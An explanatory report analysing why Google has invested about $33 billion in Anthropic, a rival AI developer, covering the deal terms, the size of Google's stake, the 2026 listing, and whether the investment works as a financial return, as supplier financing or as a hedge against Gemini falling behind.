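# Why Google finances Anthropic, a rival AI developer that stresses safety

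## What Google has put into Anthropic and what it receives

Anthropic, an American artificial intelligence company founded in 2021, develops a family of models called Claude, which competes with Google's Gemini. Google put roughly $33 billion into Anthropic between 2022 and November 2026, and is one of its two largest outside shareholders, along with Amazon. Google also rents computing power to Anthropic and sells Claude to its own business customers. The prospectus for Anthropic's public share offering describes the big cloud computing providers (mainly Google, Amazon and Microsoft) as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026).

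### Anthropic and its safety claims

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The accounts of why they left are mostly second-hand but broadly agree. Mollman (2023), in *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger*, described a group disillusioned with strategic and cultural shifts at OpenAI. A former OpenAI employee, unnamed in the article, said that the company's leaders paid lip service to safety and that this "often seemed like just a fig leaf for business concerns". Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google* says more bluntly that the founders felt OpenAI was doing too little to control the harmful effects of its models. These accounts concern the founders' reasons in 2021 and are weak evidence of how Anthropic behaves now that it has $33.2 billion of revenue in nine months.

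Anthropic bases its safety claims on its legal form and its research. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside returns to shareholders. Willison (2026) published the stated purpose from its Delaware incorporation documents, which is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". In its research, Anthropic uses a method it calls Constitutional AI, in which developers write principles in ordinary language and train a model to improve its own answers by following them. In its prospectus, the company warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI and presents its own approach, with guardrails and restricted access to some capabilities, as different from a typical company's (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*,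 2026).

Anthropic's spending on safety research is harder to establish, since its draft prospectus gave no figure, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026). The company did publish figures for one week in July 2026, when safety work used 6% of its computing power for AI research and development and 12% of the computing power for research driven by AI systems. In the same draft, it described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as necessary to stay competitive, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on the industry to slow down. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the final document as playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

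For these reasons, the neutral term "safety-branded developer" fits Anthropic best. Anthropic clearly presents its attention to AI risk as a main reason to trust it, work for it or buy from it, and the term applies whether or not its conduct supports that claim.

Claude and Gemini compete most directly for business customers. Google reaches far more consumers. Its Gemini app has a billion users, according to International Business Times' *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss, Ad Slowdown* (2026). In October 2026 it released two new models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic earns much of its money from companies that use Claude to write software and handle office work, and nearly 12,000 organisations now spend at least $100,000 a year with it. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion (Asianet Newsable, 2026), compared with $30.7 billion for Google's whole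 cloud business, some of which came from Anthropic. Companies that prefer Claude to Gemini can buy it through their Google Cloud accounts.

### The money

Google and Anthropic published little about the early rounds, so the record comes from the press and from filings that surfaced later. *Anthropic in talks with Google for multibillion-dollar cloud deal* (Metz, Ludlow and Alba, 2025) lists the investments of 2023 and early 2025. Data Center Dynamics' *Google owns 14 percent of generative AI business Anthropic* adds a loan planned for September 2025. Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* covers the April 2026 announcement, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports the later prospectus's figures on Google. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) covers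 the purchase at the listing.

| When | Sum | Terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, public in February 2023 | about $300 million | roughly 10% of the company | Mollman |
| 2023 | $2 billion | committed that year | Metz and colleagues |
| Early 2025 | $1 billion | further investment | Metz and colleagues |
| September 2025 | $750 million | convertible debt, as planned | Data Center Dynamics |
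| April 2026 | $10 billion | cash, valuing Anthropic at $350 billion | Axios |
| By October 2026 | about $10 billion | drawn from the further $30 billion promised in April | inferred from totals in Hindustan Times |
| November 2026 | $10 billion | non-voting shares at the listing price | Infobae |

The deal announced in April was for up to $40 billion, with $10 billion at once and up to $30 billion later. According to the October prospectus, Google has already invested about $23 billion and will invest another $20 billion if Anthropic meets performance targets. These figures are consistent with the April deal. Google had invested between $3 billion and $4 billion before 2026, which implies that it paid about $20 billion during 2026. That would be the $10 billion from April and roughly $10 billion more, leaving $20 billion of the original $40 billion.

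Hindustan Times mentions the outstanding $20 billion twice, once as a commitment and once as "remaining financing capacity". These are almost certainly the same money, since two separate sums would take Google's promises well past anything announced in April. Under the agreement, which NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* dates to March, Google could buy up to $10 billion of shares alongside the public offering, with any purchase deducted from the $20 billion. Google bought the full amount, so it has now paid about $30 billion of the $40 billion, and about $10 billion remains available.

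Much of the earlier money went in as convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a price fixed in advance. Infobae gives conversion prices of about $2.09 or $5.05 a share for the notes held by Google and Amazon, depending on the year, while the public paid $83. At that price, Google's last $10 billion bought about 120 million shares, or about 7% of its present holding, so most of its stake came from earlier, less visible rounds.

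### The listing and the size of the stake

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. It was the first standalone frontier developer, a company that trains some of the most capable AI models, to go public. The public offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz of Bloomberg. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock in a private sale at the same price, including $10 billion each from Google and Nvidia.

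After the listing, Google held about 1.77 billion shares, or 13.7% of Anthropic's capital stock. Asianet Newsable valued them at about $147 billion at the offer price and $198 billion at the $111.50 the shares reached on the first day. The percentage dates from just before Anthropic enlarged the offering, so Google's actual stake is probably slightly lower.

Published figures for Google's stake in Anthropic differ, mostly because they count different things. Bloomberg calculated from the October prospectus that Google held at least 6.6%, while Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) put the stake at about 12.6% shortly before the listing.

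Bloomberg used a "fully diluted" count, which includes existing shares and those that would be created if everyone with a right to new shares took them up. Capital stock includes only shares already issued. A fully diluted valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares, whereas the 13.7% figure implies about 13 billion. Google's 1.77 billion shares are a little under 10% of the larger number.

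Missing information probably explains the remaining gap to 6.6%. Bloomberg left out the $300 million investment of 2022 because Anthropic did not detail it in the October filing, so the figure is given as "at least". National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) noted that the ownership data was still incomplete in the amended version of November 2. The 13.7% comes from a later amendment and includes the shares Google was about to buy. It is the better figure for what Google owns now. The fully diluted figure is more useful for estimating the share of Anthropic's value Google would keep if every outstanding claim turned into stock.

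Google's percentage stake in Anthropic has hardly grown in more than a year. Google already held 14% in 2025, before it made most of its investment. Anthropic has since issued shares to many other investors, so Google had to keep investing to hold roughly the same percentage. Its stake is also capped at 14.99%, though Google has the right to waive the cap.

### What Google gets and what it does without

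In return for its investment, Google holds Anthropic shares, which gain about $1.8 billion in value for every $1 rise in Anthropic's share price. Google also sells Anthropic compute (the chips, data centers and power used to train and run AI models) under a contract that requires Anthropic to pay at least $114.5 billion through 2033, even if it doesn't use the capacity. When a Google Cloud customer buys Claude, Google bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic.

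Google's investment does not give it control of Anthropic. Its Class N shares carry no vote except where the law requires one, and they become ordinary voting shares only when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. According to filings that Data Center Dynamics reported on in 2025, Google had no board seat and no right to send an observer. The reported terms also do not give Google ownership of the models. It resells access to Claude, which remains Anthropic's product.

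Two other groups control Anthropic, and International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes their powers. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and four of them can decide an ordinary question, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

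### Motive, stated reason and effect

Google is spending $33 billion on a competitor and gets no vote in return. Explanations of why it does so often conflate three things that need different evidence.

Outsiders have to use Google's conduct to infer why its executives approved the investment. They can look at which terms Google pressed for, which it gave up, when it bought and what else it was buying at the time. This inference is weaker than it looks because the two companies negotiated every term. Google's lack of voting rights could mean that it wanted only a financial return, or that it wished to avoid scrutiny from competition regulators. It could also mean that Anthropic refused to sell votes to a rival at any price, in which case it is better evidence of Anthropic's motives than of Google's.

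When the partnership became known in February 2023, Amodei said that it "gives us the cloud infrastructure performance and scale we need", as Mollman reported. That explains why Anthropic wanted the partnership, but not why Google did. Google has often kept quiet when an explanation would have been most useful. It declined to comment on the talks over computing power in October 2025, and it did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's questions about the prospectus a year later. Its executives' public statements are evidence of motive only so far as the company's conduct agrees with them, since a public company has reasons to describe its investments in ways that please shareholders and regulators.

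Google's reasons for investing in Anthropic don't show what effect the money had. Even if Google invested purely for profit, its billions could pay for safety research that Anthropic would otherwise have had to cut. The money could also buy chips for developing more powerful models in faster succession, even if some Google executives chose Anthropic because they worried about AI risk. Judging the effect requires knowing what Anthropic did with the money and what it would have done without it.

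## When financing a rival pays, and the plain case for a good investment

The simplest explanation for Google's investment is that its executives expected Anthropic's shares to rise. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, came close to saying this in April 2026 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Collison asked whether Google should have borrowed more and bought more minority stakes. Pichai answered that a company should put every dollar it can into its own projects while it expects good returns from them, and that Google had invested some of its excess money in other companies. He called this being "good stewards of capital" and gave Stripe, SpaceX and Anthropic as examples.

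Pichai was answering a friendly question, and one of his three examples was the interviewer's own company. Nobody asked why Google would finance a direct competitor of Gemini.

His account also fits Google's early purchases better than its recent ones. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet's free cash flow (cash from operations minus spending on buildings and equipment) was −$5.9 billion, negative for the first time as a listed company, according to Financial Express' *Google earnings fine print*. In its filing for that quarter, Alphabet (2026) reported issuing $51.8 billion of bonds since January and raising $49.5 billion from new common and preferred shares. Over the same six months, the original cost of its stakes in unlisted companies rose by $19.2 billion, so by the end of June Google had probably paid Anthropic most of the roughly $20 billion it invested in 2026 before the public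 offering.

Alphabet held $242.5 billion in cash and securities on top of what it raised from lenders and new shareholders, though the money it raised is hardly excess in the ordinary sense. Pichai told Collison that shortages of memory chips, chip-making capacity and permits were holding back data centers. If those shortages keep Alphabet from turning another $10 billion into working data centers this year, it can still use the money to buy shares.

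### The return so far

At the offer price of $83 a share, Google's stake was worth about $147 billion, or 4.5 times what it had invested. At the first day's price of $111.50, it was worth six times the investment. The 4.5 multiple understates the return on Google's earlier investments, because its last $10 billion bought shares at $83 and had not yet gained anything at that price. The earlier $23 billion had grown to about $137 billion.

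Google could not collect these sums by selling quickly, because a sale that large would push the price down. It holds 1.77 billion shares, while Anthropic and its founders sold about 980 million in the whole public offering, as Asianet Newsable reported.

Alphabet recorded most of the gain before Anthropic went public. Alphabet revalues its stake in a private company when that company sells similar shares at a new price, even if Alphabet has sold nothing. In the second quarter of 2026 it reported gains of $99.0 billion on shares, bringing the half-year total to $135.9 billion, compared with $11.0 billion a year earlier. The second-quarter gains accounted for $6.26 of Alphabet's $9.11 in earnings per share, according to Fortune (2026).

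Alphabet's filing attributes the gains mainly to SpaceX and "a private company", which is almost certainly Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions* reported that people familiar with the matter had identified Anthropic as the unnamed company behind part of a $10.7 billion gain in late 2025. The size of Alphabet's later gain also fits. Alphabet gained $77.4 billion on unlisted shares in the second quarter of 2026, when a funding round raised Anthropic's valuation from $380 billion to $965 billion. A 14% stake would have gained about $82 billion from that rise, and Bank of America estimated the gain at about $80 billion, according to Financial Express.

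Such gains can reverse. In the next quarter Alphabet reported an $8.7 billion loss on its equity investments, which TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* attributes to SpaceX's falling share price.

### The break-even condition

An investor in an unrelated company only needs the shares to do well. Google also has to count what a stronger Anthropic costs Gemini. Funding a rival pays when

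R + mC − L > 0

Here R is the profit on the shares. C is the extra compute that Google sells because it invested, and m is the fraction of those sales that it keeps as profit. L is the Gemini profit that Google loses only because its investment made Anthropic stronger. L excludes profit from customers Gemini would have lost to Claude anyway, so it can be small even when the two compete fiercely.

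The result depends heavily on L, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that R is $3 billion, C is $20 billion and m is 0.3, so that the shares and the compute sales together bring in $9 billion (3 + 6). If Google's money is decisive, meaning that Anthropic would have been much weaker without it, L might be $12 billion, which leaves Google $3 billion worse off than if it had refused. If the money is replaceable, meaning that others would have supplied it on similar terms, Anthropic is just as strong either way, so L is 0 and Google comes out $9 billion ahead.

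Google could not be sure whether its money was decisive. If it put the probability at p, its expected result was 9 − 12p, which is positive as long as p is below 75%. If Anthropic would have rented the same chips from Google without any investment, C is 0 and both results fall by 6, to −9 if the money was decisive and +3 if it was not.

The invented margin of 0.3 is realistic for Google's cloud business as a whole. In the third quarter of 2026, that business earned $11.1 billion on revenue of $30.7 billion, a margin of 36%, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*. A year earlier, the margin was about 24%. A customer as large as Anthropic may have negotiated a lower price, which would reduce Google's margin on the contract.

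At a 30% margin, the $114.5 billion that Anthropic must spend with Google through 2033 would earn Google about $34 billion in profit, roughly what Google has invested. That is the most profit the investment could have added, because it assumes that Anthropic would have bought none of this compute without it. The profit also protects Google against losing its investment less than it seems to, because if Anthropic failed, its shares would collapse and it might be unable to pay for the compute.

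Adding that $34 billion to the $114 billion paper profit at the offer price gives $148 billion, which is how large L would have to be for the investment to have lost money so far. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* gives Alphabet's market value on November 16 as $3.49 trillion, so the break-even loss is a little over 4% of it. That would be a large loss, but investors could easily mark Alphabet down by 4% if they came to think that Gemini had permanently lost business customers to Claude. Only the part of that loss caused by Google's own money would count toward L.

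R and L also tend to rise together. When many investors are willing to fund a company, they bid up its price until the expected return is ordinary. A company that few investors want to fund is more likely to be a bargain, and it depends more on those who do invest. Google's $2 billion in 2023 was therefore more likely to be decisive than its purchase in November 2026, when it supplied about 9% of the $107.3 billion that Anthropic raised. By thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand even before the listing. Google's last $10 billion was probably close to replaceable, and that investment gained about $3.4 billion on paper on the first day.

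### Whether Google could have foreseen the return

The stake has grown to six times its cost, but it did not look like an obvious purchase to investors at the time. In 2024 the estate of FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, sold about 8% of Anthropic for a reported $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. That price valued the company at about $11 billion. A bankrupt estate sells under pressure, but the institutions that bought the shares would have bid far more if they had expected Anthropic to be worth $965 billion two years later. Its valuation was still only $61.5 billion in March 2025, according to Nolan's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026).

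Pichai's examples are also all successes. Google put about $900 million into SpaceX in 2015, and Financial Express estimates that the stake was worth up to $122 billion at its peak. Yet Alphabet's filing shows $9.1 billion of accumulated write-downs on unlisted companies that it still held in June 2026. In 2023, Google's executives could reasonably have hoped for a large return from Anthropic, but they couldn't have counted on one.

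Hindsight is less of a problem for the money that Google invested in 2026. It paid $10 billion in April at a valuation of $350 billion, and by early June other investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so Google's purchase more than doubled on paper. The two companies may have settled their price before demand for the shares jumped. Or Anthropic may have accepted a low price because Google, unlike most investors, could also offer large numbers of tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google designs. In that case the cheap shares were partly a payment for scarce compute, and it makes little sense to treat the return and the compute sales as separate motives.

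The money Google had promised but not yet paid looks less like a bargain. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Alphabet's second-quarter filing shows a $20 billion commitment to a private company as of June 30, payable in stages through 2030 if the company meets operational and financial milestones. The size and terms match the Anthropic deal.

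A cautious investor would want staged payments, since they limit the loss if the company does badly. But Alphabet valued this commitment as a liability of $457 million, whereas a right to buy shares well below their value would normally appear as an asset. The estimate depends on many modeling assumptions and is only about 2% of the commitment. Still, it suggests that Alphabet did not expect the remaining money to earn an unusual profit on the shares alone.

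### Why a rival

Google could have sought a high return from many companies. If two investments offer the same return R and only one strengthens a competitor of Gemini, Google should choose the other. A high return can therefore explain why Google wanted to invest in some company, but not why it chose Anthropic.

Google may have been unusually well placed to judge Anthropic. Pichai mentioned on Cheeky Pint that Dario Amodei once worked at Google alongside some of its leading AI researchers. Google also trains the same kind of models, so its staff could assess Anthropic's technical progress better than most fund managers. Investors often choose companies in fields they know, which for an AI developer includes other AI developers.

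Pichai may also have thought that L was small. In the same interview he said that AI did not feel like a zero-sum game. He expected the market to grow so much that there would be "room for other people", and pointed out that Amazon had done well after Google appeared. If he is right, most of Anthropic's revenue comes from new spending rather than from Gemini's customers, and L is low even if Google's money was decisive. But Pichai was mainly arguing that chatbots would not ruin Google's search business, and he added that the game can become zero-sum for a company that stops innovating.

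His argument is weaker for compute than for customers. Pichai said Google was short of computing capacity and that he spent at least an hour a week deciding how to divide it between projects. While that shortage lasts, Gemini can't use the TPUs that Anthropic rents. The margin m on a sale to Anthropic then has to cover what the same chip would have earned inside Google, so the true benefit of the sale may be well below 30% of its price.

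The two companies' documents also suggest that Google wanted more than a financial return. In its second-quarter filing, Alphabet calls the holding with the $20 billion commitment a "strategic investment". According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the holders of its non-voting shares are mainly "strategic business partners". Companies use the word "strategic" loosely, so this is only modest evidence. But the word fits the deal better than Pichai's comparison with Stripe and SpaceX, because Google's agreements with Anthropic combine shares with a very large sale of compute.

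### What each explanation predicts

Each of the other explanations is a reason for Google to invest in Anthropic even though doing so strengthens a rival. They can all be partly true, and many of the known facts, such as Google having no voting rights in Anthropic, fit several of them.

Google's behavior when Gemini is ahead is a better test than the timing of its investments, because the explanations predict different behavior in that case. Anthropic decides when to raise money, so Google may buy a stake just after a setback for Gemini only because Anthropic was raising money then.

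| Explanation | Timing | Contract terms | When Gemini leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good return | Google buys when the shares look cheap, whatever Gemini's position | A low price, staged payments and freedom to sell, with no need for a compute contract | Google keeps buying if the price is still attractive and sells if it is not |
| Hedge: the shares gain value if Gemini falls behind | Google buys most when Gemini is behind or its prospects are uncertain | A large claim on Anthropic's value, with little need for votes | Google buys less or lets its percentage shrink |
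| Supplier financing: part of the money returns as compute purchases | New investments arrive together with new compute orders | Anthropic must spend a minimum sum with Google | Google keeps investing while it has spare chips to rent out |
| Preventing exclusivity: no other cloud provider becomes the only supplier or seller of Claude | Google invests soon after Anthropic makes deals with Amazon or Microsoft | Google keeps the right to supply compute and sell Claude | Google keeps investing, because its cloud customers still ask for Claude |
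| Antitrust: a minority stake avoids the scrutiny of a takeover | Google prefers small stakes while regulators are watching large technology companies | No votes, no board seat and a limit on the stake | Google still avoids control, unless regulators become more lenient |
| Reputation: Google benefits from Anthropic's safety label | Google invests or publicizes the partnership when public concern about AI risk is high | Conditions on safety work, or joint public commitments | Google keeps investing, because a better model does not give it a safer image |

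## A hedge against Google DeepMind falling behind

Google DeepMind, the division of Google that builds Gemini, may fall behind its rivals. If Claude wins the business customers that Gemini loses, Google's shares in Anthropic should gain value as its own AI business weakens. *Google is investing up to $40 billion in a company*, an opinionated article published by The Next Web in April 2026, describes Google's investment as "hedging against Gemini's inadequacy."

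A hedge is a holding that gains value when its owner's main business loses value. Diversification only requires holdings that don't all rise and fall together. Google's stake in Stripe counts as diversification because the payments business has little to do with whether companies prefer Gemini or Claude. An option is the right, but not the obligation, to do something later on terms fixed now. Its holder can wait and decide not to use it, whereas a shareholder has already paid for the share and bears the loss if it falls.

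### A two-case example

Suppose, using invented numbers, Google's AI business earns 100 if Gemini leads and 40 if Claude leads, and the two cases are equally likely. Google can buy a stake in Anthropic for 30. The stake will be worth 10 if Gemini leads and 50 if Claude does.

| | Gemini leads | Claude leads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI profit without the stake | 100 | 40 | 70 |
| Gain or loss on the stake | −20 | +20 | 0 |
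| Total | 80 | 60 | 70 |

The stake costs 30 and is worth 30 on average, so Google's average profit stays at 70. But the gap between its profits in the good and bad cases shrinks from 60 to 20. With a stake one and a half times as large, Google would earn 70 in either case.

An investor looking only for an unusually good return would have no reason to buy this stake. A hedger would buy it at 30 and might even pay 32, accepting a slightly lower average result in exchange for a safer one.

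The hedge costs Google more if its money makes Claude more likely to lead. For example, if the investment raises the chance of Claude leading from 50% to 60%, the shares are worth 4 more on average, but Google's own AI business earns 6 less, and the overall average falls to 68. This loss of 6 is L in the break-even condition.

The stake also protects Google only if Anthropic is the rival that pulls ahead. If OpenAI pulled ahead of both companies, Google's AI profit might be 40 and the stake worth 10, for a total of 20 after subtracting the stake's cost, compared with 40 if Google had never invested. A general slump in demand for AI would have the same effect, because it would hurt both Gemini and Claude.

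Claude can also succeed without Gemini failing. In February 2026, Wall Street investors favored both Google and Anthropic because both seemed to be winning business customers, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). The article also cites data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, in which about 79% of OpenAI's customers also paid for Anthropic. That overlap concerns OpenAI rather than Google, but if companies commonly buy several models, Google's AI profits and Anthropic's share price will often rise together. Google's stake is then more like diversification within one industry than a hedge.

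The stake is also small compared with Google. A 10% fall in Alphabet's market value in mid-November 2026 would have cost its shareholders about $349 billion. To offset that loss, Google's 1.77 billion Anthropic shares would have had to rise from $83 to about $280, which would have made Anthropic worth about $3.7 trillion, more than Alphabet. The stake could offset the loss of a good part of Gemini's business customers, but not serious damage to Google's search business.

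### Money without the model

If Gemini fell far behind, Google's stake in Anthropic would compensate it only financially. Google would still have to run Search, Gmail and Android on the weaker model or buy a better one from another company.

Google can already use and resell Claude, but only as a customer and distributor. Anthropic also sells Claude through Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, so offering it would give Google no technical lead over either company. Anthropic could also cut off Google's access, and non-voting shares would give Google no power to stop it. Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to its models in 2025, according to *Google’s internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted in The Star.

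Google's staff already depend on Claude to some extent. Google bars most employees from using Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, because of security concerns. But some DeepMind teams use it, including people working on Gemini, according to three former employees quoted in the same report. This helps Google's technology, but any company can use Claude Code without owning shares in Anthropic.

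A technical lag may also be hard to reverse with money. Raj Gajwani, a former Google executive, told Bloomberg that the company that wins at coding this year gets the data it needs to build the most capable model next year. Pichai told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in October 2026 that the best models will be better at developing the next ones. He also said that Google's cloud business was giving up short-term revenue so that researchers could have the compute for frontier models. He would have less reason to give up that revenue if he thought that shares in a rival could substitute for a leading model.

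Google's stake in Anthropic is only a partial hedge, as two recent departures show. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) reports that John Jumper, a Nobel laureate who had been working on AI coding at DeepMind, left for Anthropic, and that Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Gemini, went to OpenAI. Google owns a little over an eighth of Anthropic, so it keeps that fraction of any value Jumper adds there, but its Anthropic shares do not offset any of the loss of Shazeer.

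### Who holds the options

Anthropic holds the largest of the choices in the deal about how much Google invests, although journalists often describe these choices as Google's.

Under an agreement signed in March 2026, Anthropic could ask Google for up to $20 billion of further financing through December 2030. To qualify, Anthropic must satisfy conditions in certain compute agreements with third parties and meet targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months, according to the October prospectus cited in Zinner's (2026) *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Anthropic had exceeded such targets in the past, and by June 30 it had not drawn any of the $20 billion. Google may postpone the part that depends on revenue, but it can't make Anthropic take the money. Rijo reports that Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets in the contracts it filed, so outsiders can't judge how demanding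 the targets are.

Google has promised money that Anthropic can call on when it suits Anthropic, whereas a company hedging against Claude's success would want the right to buy more of Anthropic at an old price once Claude had pulled ahead. Anthropic is most likely to call on the money in a market slump, when other investors are reluctant but its revenue is still high enough to meet the targets. Such a slump would probably hurt Google's AI business too, so Google might have to pay at a bad time. This also fits Alphabet's accounts, which treat a commitment of the same size as a small liability.

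Google had an option to buy shares at the listing and used it in full, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). But it had to pay the public offering price (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use*, 2026). This protected Google much less than a fixed price would have, because if Claude had dramatically overtaken Gemini in the summer and doubled Anthropic's value, Google would have paid twice as much per share.

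The right guaranteed Google a large allocation in an offering that many investors wanted to join, although six other suppliers of Anthropic bought shares on the same day at the same price. None of the seven agreed to a lock-up, a promise not to sell for a set period. An investor seeking a return would value the freedom to sell more than a hedger would, because a hedger needs to keep the shares for as long as Gemini might fall behind.

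Google's older convertible notes were much closer to a hedge because their conversion prices were fixed in advance. They let Google buy stock at an old price after Claude had succeeded, which is what a hedger would want. At the offer price, the stock from such a note was worth between 16 and 40 times the original loan. If Anthropic had struggled instead, Google could have kept its claim as a lender, which would have been worth something if Anthropic had any money left. The notes would also have suited any investor who wanted a large gain and some protection against a loss.

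### Google's purchases and Gemini's standing

If fear about Gemini drove the investments, Google should have bought most when Gemini was behind or its prospects were uncertain.

| When | Google's investment | Gemini's standing | Fit with a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | About $300 million | Not yet in existence; ChatGPT was putting Google on the defensive | Good, but OpenAI was the main threat |
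| October 2023 | $2 billion | Announced but not released | Good, with the same reservation |
| Early 2025 | $1 billion | Improving, with no clear leader | Weak |
| Spring 2026 | $10 billion at once and up to $30 billion later | Behind Claude in coding | Strong |
| November 2026 | $10 billion | Had led public benchmarks in October | Poor, unless Google expected a short lead |

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and critics soon wrote Google off in what Semafor calls "premature obituaries". Google may have agreed to buy its first stake in Anthropic before it knew how popular ChatGPT would become. In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI was the company most likely to overtake Google, and Anthropic was a much smaller developer with a similar approach. Buying about 10% of Anthropic for $300 million was cheap protection in the unlikely case that Anthropic won. It was also an ordinary venture investment,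 a small bet on a company that might become large, and the date alone doesn't show which motive led Google to invest.

Google invested $1 billion in Anthropic in early 2025, shortly before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which topped a popular public ranking that March. Bloomberg later reported that Gemini 3 had made Google look ascendant late in the year. The only Google investment on record from the second half of 2025 is a planned $750 million loan. This fits the hedge explanation, since Google would have had less reason to hedge while its own models were doing well. But Anthropic had closed a $13 billion funding round in September (Alba, Ludlow and Metz, 2025, *Google to supply AI chips to Anthropic in multibillion-dollar deal*) and may not have needed more of Google's cash.

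The best evidence for a hedge comes from the first half of 2026, when Google paid Anthropic most of that year's $20 billion before the listing, or about 60% of everything it has invested. People interviewed by Bloomberg said Google's leaders were worried at the time about falling behind in coding tools. Google had spread Gemini's coding abilities over half a dozen products with different names, and some of its engineers preferred Claude Code. Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026) reported that Google judged Anthropic's coding models better than its own and formed a "strike team" to catch up. In a leaked memo reported by TechRadar, Google co-founder Sergey Brin called for the company to close the gap urgently.

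Bloomberg published its report on April 21 (Bloomberg Law, *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding*, 2026), three days before Anthropic announced Google's investment. The timing means little, because the companies had signed their agreement in March. Bloomberg described a shift toward Anthropic and OpenAI over "recent months", so Google's executives probably knew of the problem when they signed, though they may not have known how long it would last. By July the next Gemini Pro was months late because its coding had fallen short of internal goals, according to The Next Web's *Google’s next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule*. Pichai told analysts that month that Google was still at the frontier in many respects but needed to improve at coding (Stanciuc, *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*, 2026).

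A low price could also explain Google's purchase. According to Business Today's *Google to invest $10 billion in Anthropic, may add $30 billion more*, other investors were showing interest at valuations above $800 billion, more than twice what Google's purchase was based on. Google invested at the valuation from Anthropic's February round, not counting the new money, as Bloomberg Law's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) notes. Amazon also invested at that valuation in April, and Gemini's weakness can't explain Amazon's decision.

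Semafor's article gives a reason to doubt how much the coding gap frightened Google. It argues that Google's strength is with consumers, while Anthropic and OpenAI compete for companies and governments. If so, Google had less business to protect than its engineers' worry suggests. Still, business customers matter a great deal to Google's cloud division, and coding was the part of the AI market where they were spending heavily.

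Google's last purchase, in November 2026, is the hardest to explain as a hedge, because Google bought as many shares as its option allowed within weeks of taking the lead on several AI tests. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released in October, beat the latest public models from OpenAI and Anthropic on tests of coding, mathematics, science and office work, according to Kantrowitz. Anthropic's filing of November 2 reported no exercise of Google's option. By November 10, an updated prospectus listed Google as a $10 billion buyer, according to Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?*

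Pichai may not have expected the lead to last. He told Kantrowitz that the frontier was "very dynamic" and admitted that Google still had to do better in "pockets" of coding. A careful hedger would also invest early, because Anthropic's share price would already have risen by the time everyone could see that Gemini was behind. This defense is reasonable, but it makes the hedge explanation harder to test, because if Google should invest both when Gemini is behind and when it is ahead, the timing of an investment can't be evidence against the explanation.

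The purchase also committed Google to less new money than it seems to, because the sum came out of the $20 billion that Anthropic could later request. If Google expected Anthropic to request all of it eventually, Google was only paying half early and receiving listed shares in return. It had promised the $20 billion in March, when Gemini's position in coding was weak.

The size of the purchase is more informative than its date. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic after the listing and would have owned about 12.6% without the purchase, according to the final prospectus figures that Cape Fear Advisors published. If Anthropic's value doubled from the offer price, the extra shares, bought for $10 billion, would gain another $10 billion, or about 0.3% of Alphabet's market value. That would be a good return but very little protection against Gemini's failure.

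Google's percentage stake also hardly changed through Gemini 3's success, the coding troubles of early 2026 and the release of Gemini 4. If Google had adjusted its hedge to match its fears of falling behind, the percentage would have moved more, although the cap on the stake left little room for an increase.

### Shareholders can hedge for themselves

A standard objection in corporate finance is that shareholders can make this kind of hedge themselves. An Alphabet shareholder who fears that Claude will beat Gemini can buy Anthropic shares directly. In the two-case example, a shareholder who owned all of Google and spent 30 on the same stake would end up with the same 80 or 60. Google adds nothing by hedging for its shareholders unless it can buy on better terms than they can or needs the protection itself.

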